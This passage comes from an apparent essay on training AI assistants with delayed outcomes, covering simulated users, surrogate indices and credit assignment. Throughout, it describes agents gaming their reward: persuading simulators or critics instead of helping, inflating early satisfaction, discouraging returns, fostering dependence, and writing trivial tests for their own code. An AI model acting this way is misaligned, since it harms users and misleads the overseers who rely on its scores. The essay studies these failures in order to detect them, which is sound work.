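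They also can't keep the agent's text away from the whole simulator, because the simulated customer has to read the advice to act on it. The agent can therefore learn wording that persuades simulated customers but not real ones. Chen and colleagues found that people were more persuaded by replies that brought in new content, whereas the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. An agent might learn to phrase its warnings in the customer's own words, which would stop simulated customers from making bad purchases but have less effect on real ones. Its score would then overstate how much harm it prevents.

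The risk grows when the simulated user also sets the reward. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, assistants trained this way did better than those rewarded by a separate model that judged the conversation, and training took less computing power. But without a separate judge, any wording that persuades the simulator earns reward directly.

### Harms that are rare or permanent

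Simulation is most appealing where real hindsight comes too late. A person who loses her sight after bad medical advice isn't helped by a later correction, and people who suffer the worst harms may never give a rating. In the 2024 experiment, simulated users rated the assistant while a harmful choice still felt good. A simulation could skip ahead thirty years and show the evaluator a smoker's illness, if developers set it to run that far.

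But the world model has little evidence about rare events, and small errors in estimating their probabilities matter a great deal. Suppose an assistant recommends a remedy without asking what other medicines the user takes. The remedy is worth +1 to most people, but −5,000 to the few who suffer permanent harm from a dangerous interaction.

| Chance of permanent harm | Average value of the advice |
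|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (the real rate) | −4.0 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 0.0 |
| 1 in 10,000 (the world model's rate) | +0.5 |

The world model is wrong by less than one tenth of a percentage point, but training on its outcomes would still encourage the advice. To check directly, with 95% confidence, that the injury rate is below 1 in 5,000, developers would need to observe about 15,000 users without a single injury.

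The odds of rare harms should come from drug trials, accident records or similar sources wherever those exist. Developers also shouldn't rely on one random outcome per conversation, because even a correct injury rate of one in 1,000 would produce only about ten injuries in 10,000 conversations. They could instead show the evaluator the full range of outcomes with their probabilities, or calculate the average value of those outcomes themselves.

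Errors also accumulate in longer simulations. If a world model gets each year of someone's life right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets a decade right only 60% of the time. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a world model may not capture long chains of cause and effect, and propose simulations that change with the user's context and behaviour. Nobody has tested such a simulation on permanent harms. Developers can learn little about people in crisis from the user studies, whose participants played customers with a booking or a return to sort out.

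Where the possible harm is permanent and the odds are unknown, developers could use simulated outcomes to block advice instead of rewarding it. In the example, a user loses 1 when the agent wrongly withholds the remedy and 4 on average when it wrongly recommends it. But if the simulator predicted a possible disaster from every recommendation, this approach would train the agent to recommend nothing, so developers would also have to simulate what happens to people who go without the remedy.

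## Learning from outcomes that arrive late

When a world model is too unreliable to replace real outcomes, developers can wait for those outcomes or train on early measurements that predict them.

### What waiting costs

Suppose an assistant gives advice in 10,000 conversations a week, and its developers replace it after 13 weeks. If outcomes take a week to appear, the developers can score 120,000 conversations before replacing it. If outcomes take eight weeks, they can score 50,000, and if outcomes take a year, they can score none. They can still use the late results to train a successor, but those results are of little use if the successor gives different advice.

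Online platforms have the same problem on a larger scale. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and some run more than 100,000. A typical experiment lasts between three days and three months, but the companies care about results over a quarter or a year.

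Late outcomes are also noisy, because many things unrelated to the advice happen to a person in a year. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), who work on podcast recommendations at Spotify, compare measuring a recommendation's long-term effect to measuring how one unhealthy meal affects lifetime health. If good advice raised people's satisfaction with life a year later by a tenth of a standard deviation, a trial would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the effect were a hundredth of a standard deviation, the trial would need about 160,000 per group.

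Following users also reduces their privacy. To connect career advice with its result, a developer has to keep the conversation, know who the user was and find out what happened to their job. BITE, a browser extension that asked eight people to rate chatbot answers twice, had to read their Gmail messages to work out when to ask. Some people will refuse to be followed, and they may be the ones who asked about the most sensitive matters. Developers could then miss the outcomes in cases where bad advice does the most harm.

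### Predicting the late outcome

A surrogate metric is an early measurement that predicts an outcome arriving much later. Cancer researchers, for example, use tumour size as a surrogate for survival. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several such measurements into one prediction in *The Surrogate Index*. A developer who wanted to know whether a new shopping assistant leaves customers happier after a year would use the method as follows:

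1. Take records of past customers that contain both early measurements and the one-year outcome, and fit a formula that predicts the outcome. The prediction is the surrogate index.
2. Assign new customers at random to the old assistant or the new one, and take the same early measurements.
3. Apply the formula to each new customer.
4. Subtract the average prediction for the old assistant's customers from the average for the new one's.

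In symbols, the index is

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

where Y is the late outcome, S the early measurements and X what the developer knew about the customer beforehand. The developer never needs to see Y for the new customers.

The method rests on three assumptions. The first is that the two groups of customers don't differ in some way that affects the results, which random assignment takes care of. The second, comparability, is that the early measurements predict the outcome equally well for past and new customers. The third, surrogacy, is that the early measurements capture everything about the assistant that affects the late outcome. Once the developer knows a customer's early measurements and characteristics, knowing which assistant she talked to then doesn't help predict that outcome.

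### How persuasion breaks the surrogacy assumption

Suppose the early measurement is whether a customer is satisfied after a week. In the past records, 80% of satisfied customers were still happy with their purchase after a year, compared with 30% of dissatisfied ones. The index is then 0.3 for a dissatisfied customer and 0.8 for a satisfied one. The developer tries out two new assistants, one that matches customers to products better and one that only talks better. (The figures are invented.)

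| | Old assistant | Better matcher | Better talker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied after a week | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Predicted to be happy after a year | 55% | 65% | 65% |
| Actually happy after a year | 55% | 65% | 55% |
| Satisfied customers who are happy after a year | 80% | 80% | 66% |

The better talker persuades a fifth of its customers to feel satisfied early on, though the products suit them no better. Their chance of being happy after a year stays at 30%, so the index shows a 10-point gain for the better talker that never occurs.

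The surrogacy assumption fails because a product that suits the customer causes both week-one satisfaction and happiness a year later, and the first doesn't cause the second. In the past, satisfaction was a good sign that the product suited the customer, but persuasion raises satisfaction without changing the product. The comparability assumption fails slightly too, because satisfaction was a better sign of a suitable product among past customers than it is in the new experiment. When half the customers get each assistant, 8.3 of the 10 points of error come from the surrogacy failure and 1.7 from the comparability failure, according to Athey and colleagues' formula.

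During the first year, the developer sees only the top two rows, which are identical for the two new assistants. Athey and colleagues prove that the assumptions have no testable implications when the experiment lacks the late outcome and the past records don't show who received the treatment, so more data of the same kind would not help.

Athey and colleagues discuss a similar case, where a clickbait advertisement gets clicks from people who have no interest in the product. If past advertisements were informative, clicks would have predicted purchases, and an index built on clicks would overestimate the clickbait's effect on purchases. They suggest adding to the index the time people spend on the seller's website, which clickbait is less likely to raise. A shopping assistant's developer could add whether customers returned the product or used it in the first month. *The Proximal Surrogate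 Index* (2026) proposes another correction, for cases where something unobserved affects both the early measurements and the late outcome.

### Tests of the index

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job programme from the 1980s, Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN), which helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside County, the original researchers randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a comparison group. A later study by Hotz, Imbens and Klerman followed both groups for nine years, or 36 quarters. The programme raised the average employment rate over that period by 6.4 percentage points.

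Athey and colleagues then set aside the late results from Riverside and tried to estimate them with the index. They fitted it on 13,725 people in three other Californian locations, using employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the first few quarters. The table compares the index's estimates with those made by assuming that the early effect on employment would last.

| Quarters of early data | Estimate if the early effect lasted (points) | Estimate from the index (points) |
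|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The programme pushed people to take any job quickly, so its effect started large and then faded. With six quarters of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the true result, seven and a half years before that result was available. It predicted an earnings gain of $239 a quarter, and the true gain was $249.

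The late results also let Athey and colleagues check the assumptions. With six quarters of data, they found no sign that surrogacy failed. Comparability did fail, since people in Riverside worked about 1.1 points less over the nine years than people elsewhere with the same early records, but the estimate was still close. Without the surrogacy assumption, the same six quarters would have been consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points, so nearly all the precision came from that assumption.

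The test was also easier than predicting the effects of advice, because the first six quarters made up a sixth of the outcome and a job programme can't easily make someone without a job look employed in official records.

In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) repeated the exercise on nine long-running trials in development economics, including trials of cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy, with outcomes 5 to 20 years later. On average, the index underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations, and its standard errors were about half those from the real long-term results. The error was no smaller when the formula predicted the late outcome more accurately in past data. Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound, but that wouldn't be safe for a persuasive assistant. They attribute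 the underestimate partly to benefits that came about in ways the early measurements didn't capture, whereas persuasion raises the early measurements without improving the later outcome.

The largest test from a company covers 200 randomized experiments on Netflix's personalization algorithms. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compares launch decisions based on a surrogate index, which uses 14 days of data, with decisions based on 63 days of data. It reports that the two agreed about 95% of the time. The 63-day results supported 79% of the changes selected using the index, and those selections included 65% of all the changes that the 63-day results supported. None of the selected changes was significantly harmful in the 63-day results.

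The agreement figure overstates how well the index works. About 79% of the changes had no significant effect after 63 days, so a rule that rejected every change would have agreed that often. The index found no significant effect for 86.5% of changes, so its agreement with the 63-day results on significance can't have exceeded 92.5%. Zhang and colleagues' practical argument is stronger. They argue that running 53% more experiments would make up for the good changes the index misses, and that cutting experiments from two months to two weeks could make room for up to 300% more.

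### When early and late results point in opposite directions

Most of the experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop thought that changes rarely help early and harm later, or the reverse. They named a few exceptions, including changes to the quality of what users see. Several examples come from companies' own experiments.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook reduced its filters against clickbait and similar content for a random group | Posts shown rose about 0.4% after a month | Overall activity was lower after two years |
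| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time fell 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time was higher than in the comparison group after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell at first | Time spent was higher after a year |

In each case, the content attracted people more than it rewarded them, as a product sold with exaggerated claims does. Reversals may be rare among the changes that engineers choose to test, but an agent trained on an early measurement searches for whatever raises that measurement, so it could find many of them.

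Averages can mislead even without persuasion. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a change that pleases loyal users and slightly annoys those who are close to leaving. Suppose 90% of users are loyal and spend 10 more minutes a week on an app, while the other 10% spend 10 minutes less and an extra 5% of them cancel. Average use rises by 8 minutes a week, but cancellations rise by half a percentage point. An assistant that flatters the users who already like it and irritates those who doubt it could produce this pattern.

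An assistant also continues to influence its user after the early measurement. A first-week measurement can't capture the effect of messages sent in the tenth week, so a permanent change to a service breaks the surrogacy assumption almost by definition. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* adapts the method to continuing treatments by modelling how the treatment in each period affects the next period. It reports better estimates than existing methods on two experiments with more than a million WeChat users each.

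### Recommenders trained for the long term

Some companies already train deployed systems on estimates of long-term results. The most detailed published example is Spotify's podcast recommender, which Maystre and colleagues describe in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*. The shows people are most likely to try often aren't the ones they are most likely to keep listening to, so the system estimates both how likely someone is to try a show and how much trying it would strengthen their habit of listening to it over the following months.

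In an invented example, 10% of listeners would try show A and then listen to it for 20 more minutes on average over 60 days, while 6% would try show B and listen for 100 more. A recommender that maximizes first listens would choose show A, but show B has a higher expected value, at 6 minutes per recommendation compared with 2.

In one randomized experiment, the method increased the listening that Spotify attributes to its recommendations by 81% over 60 days among affected users. This figure excludes other listening, so total listening rose by less. A larger experiment found significant improvements across the app, although the method changed only a small part of it.

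The system reduces noise by predicting only how much the user listens to the recommended show, because total listening over two months also depends on holidays, moods and every other recommendation. In illustrative tests on past data, this narrower target and the structure built around it reduced the data needed by a factor of up to 120,000 compared with a generic method. The developer of a shopping assistant could similarly track how a television works out for the customer who bought it, instead of tracking her overall happiness. But the developer would then miss the purchase's other effects on her life, such as the debt she took on to buy it.

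YouTube's system, which Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) describe in *Learned Ranking Function*, decides the order of videos on a page. It scores each video by

[click / (click + leave)] × lift

where "click" and "leave" are the chances that the user clicks on the video or abandons the page when she reaches it. Lift is the satisfaction that the system expects from her over time if she clicks, minus what it expects if she leaves. Subtracting matters because someone who leaves one page may come back through another, and the video shouldn't get credit for satisfaction that she would have had anyway.

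Google launched the system in stages. A simple version improved YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21% (95% interval 0.04% to 0.38%) over the earlier hand-designed formula. Adding the click and leave probabilities improved the measure by another 0.66% (0.60% to 0.72%). The system trains continuously on the last few days of user records, so it can learn only about effects that appear within days, while Spotify's can learn about habits that take two months to form.

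A recommender can also use early measurements without treating them as the final result. The algorithm in *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and Lalmas, 2023) starts with a rough estimate of how well a piece of content will do over several weeks and revises it as each partial result comes in. It did substantially better than optimizing the early measurement or waiting for the full result. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) likewise found that choosing whom to target based on one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat existing practice, while an index that predicted 18-month revenue matched the real effect after only one month.

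All of these systems aim to increase listening, viewing or revenue, which are only loosely related to whether people are better off. An assistant that made its users dependent on it would do well on all of these measures, both early and late. Even with a perfectly accurate surrogate, the developer would still be training the wrong behaviour.

### Which step deserves the credit

When a late outcome arrives, the developer still has to decide what caused it, a problem researchers call credit assignment. Maystre and colleagues ask whether, when a listener returns to a podcast every week, the credit should go to the recommendation that introduced her to it or to the later ones that reminded her of it.

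Suppose an assistant takes five steps to sell a television, and a month later the customer finds that it doesn't suit her, so the outcome is −1. Simple outcome training discourages all five steps equally, including the useful ones. Return redistribution, which RUDDER made well known, and hindsight credit assignment both handle this better.

In return redistribution, a network learns from many finished episodes to predict the final outcome from the record so far. Each step then receives the change in that prediction as its reward.

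Hindsight credit assignment compares how often the agent takes a step with how often it took that step in episodes that ended the same way. The credit is

(1 − π / h) × outcome

where π is the usual probability of the step at that point and h is its probability given the outcome. A step that is equally common whatever the outcome gets no credit or blame. The table shows both methods, with invented figures and a prediction of 0 before the first step.

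| Step | Predicted outcome afterwards | Credit from redistribution | Usual probability (π) | Probability in failures (h) | Hindsight credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Asks what she needs | 0.2 | +0.2 | 50% | 40% | +0.25 |
| 2. Reads all the listings | 0.6 | +0.4 | 60% | 30% | +1.00 |
| 3. Recommends a set without the feature she needs | −0.8 | −1.4 | 20% | 90% | −0.78 |
| 4. Takes the payment | −0.8 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
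| 5. Books the delivery | −0.8 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Both methods assign the penalty to the bad recommendation and not to the steps around it. The redistributed rewards add up to −0.8, and the remaining −0.2 is the part of the outcome that the network didn't predict. Developers can spread that remainder over the steps so that the rewards have the same total as the original outcome. The behaviour that earned the most reward before then still does.

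The hindsight credit for step 3 differs from the redistributed reward in this one episode. But some customers will be happy with a set that lacks the feature, and the average hindsight credit over many episodes with happy and unhappy customers is also −1.4.

Both methods still have to wait for the final outcome, but the agent learns more from each outcome. It also learns more efficiently from a flawed one. In the MONA programming experiment, where the agent wrote tests for its own program, both methods would trace a high score back to the agent's trivial tests and reinforce writing them.

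### Partial progress and learned critics in 2026

Language agents that browse the web or use tools may take dozens of steps before they learn whether they succeeded. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) shows why outcome rewards work badly for these agents. If a task has n parts and the agent gets each right with probability p, the useful signal in each attempt shrinks in proportion to p^(n/2). With p = 0.8, an agent completes a five-part task 33% of the time, a 20-part task about 1% of the time and a 50-part task about once in 70,000 attempts.

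Fu and colleagues break a worked solution to each problem into intermediate results and reward the agent for each new one it reaches. With these rewards alone, an agent that collects many intermediate results but never finishes could earn more than one that solves the problem by a different route, so they give full marks to any attempt that reaches the answer. The method improved the agent on very hard mathematics problems, where training on outcomes alone made no progress.

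Their proof that partial credit doesn't change which behaviour is best assumes that some agent could solve the problem every time, which is rarely possible when giving advice. Suppose a task is worth five points. One approach always earns four points but never succeeds, while another succeeds 70% of the time, earning all five points, and otherwise earns none. The first averages 4 points and the second 3.5, so training would favour the approach that always fails. An adviser rewarded for asking about needs and comparing prices could learn to do both well and still recommend the wrong television.

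In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for a worked solution by training a critic, a model that estimates how well an episode will go. They first tested the critics that ordinary training produces. From the same point in a task, they tried several actions, ran the task to the end several times after each one, and checked whether the critics ranked the actions correctly. The rankings were fairly accurate near the end of a task but close to chance far from the end.

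Their system, SCALE, adds a second prediction, the probability p_t that the task will eventually succeed given the record up to step t. The credit for an action is the change in that probability, plus a discounted share of later changes:

credit = (p_(t+1) − p_t) + λ(p_(t+2) − p_(t+1)) + λ²(p_(t+3) − p_(t+2)) + …

SCALE replaces the last probability in the sum with the real result, 1 or 0. It also gives this credit less weight when the critic's recent predictions were poor. Across five sets of tasks, it beat the comparison methods in most settings, by up to 4.1 percentage points.

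The critic reads the agent's words, so a persuasive agent might influence it. Suppose the critic estimates that the television customer has an 80% chance of a good result before the bad recommendation. A persuasive pitch leads it to raise that estimate to 90%, the next step leaves the estimate unchanged, and the purchase then fails. The credit for the recommendation depends on λ.

| λ | Credit for the bad recommendation |
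|---|---|
| 0 | +0.10 |
| 0.5 | −0.13 |
| 1 | −0.80 |

With λ at 0, the agent is rewarded for misleading the critic, and its last action is blamed for the bad result. With λ at 1, the critic's mistake cancels out because the credit is the real result minus the estimate from before the pitch. A lower λ reduces noise from later events but rewards the agent more for misleading the critic. Retraining the critic on new outcomes should eventually correct the mistake, unless the agent finds new ways to mislead it first.

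"Long-horizon" in this research means that a task takes many steps, not that it takes a long time. In both papers, a program can check the result as soon as the agent finishes. Neither method has been tried on advice whose outcome takes months to arrive.

### Nearer targets and periodic checks

An earlier measurement gives developers a faster signal, and gives the agent an easier target to exploit.

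| What earns the reward | How long it takes | How an agent could raise it without a better purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at the end of the chat | Minutes | Oversell the television |
| Satisfaction in the first week | A week | Warn her that the picture takes a month to settle |
| Index of returns and early use | A month | Talk her out of returning it until it is too late |
| Whether she would buy it again | A year | Change what she wants from a television |

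Sigerson and colleagues report a similar worry from one of their experts. A platform might find that users who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, and so send a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 would rise, but it would no longer predict activity on day 60 very well. The experts generally agreed that an index works only for changes similar to those it was built on. Training an agent against an index keeps producing new behaviour, so the training itself can make the index outdated.

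The remedy is to check the index against real outcomes from time to time. Developers would randomly assign users to the new assistant or the old one, wait for the outcomes, and compare the actual difference between the groups with the predicted one. The experts agreed that a few long experiments are enough to tell whether an index is working, although building an index from experiments alone takes at least as many experiments as it has components.

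This kind of check needs few people if the error is large. In the example of the better talker, the index predicted a 10-point gain that didn't exist. With about 390 customers in each group, a test would have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of that size, so finding none would be evidence against the prediction. Detecting a one-point gain with the same probability would take about 39,000 in each group. Following only a few hundred volunteers per group also limits the loss of privacy.

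Checks can take less than a year. The workshop's experts said the effect of changing what users see on social media reaches half its final size after about a month. If a real 10-point gain grew at that rate, a check would need the following numbers.

| Months since the change | Gain visible by then (points) | Customers needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 1,550 |
| 3 | 8.8 | 510 |
| 12 | 10.0 | 390 |

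A check after three months would thus identify the better talker nine months sooner, but it would need about a third more customers. It could mislead if early and late results differ in direction, as they did in Facebook's clickbait experiment, so some groups should be followed to the end.

Companies usually stop experiments that go badly, which leaves them little evidence about how well an index predicts harm. Developers of an assistant can avoid this by withdrawing a bad version but continuing to follow the people who used it. When a check fails, they can refit the index with the new results or return to the earlier version.
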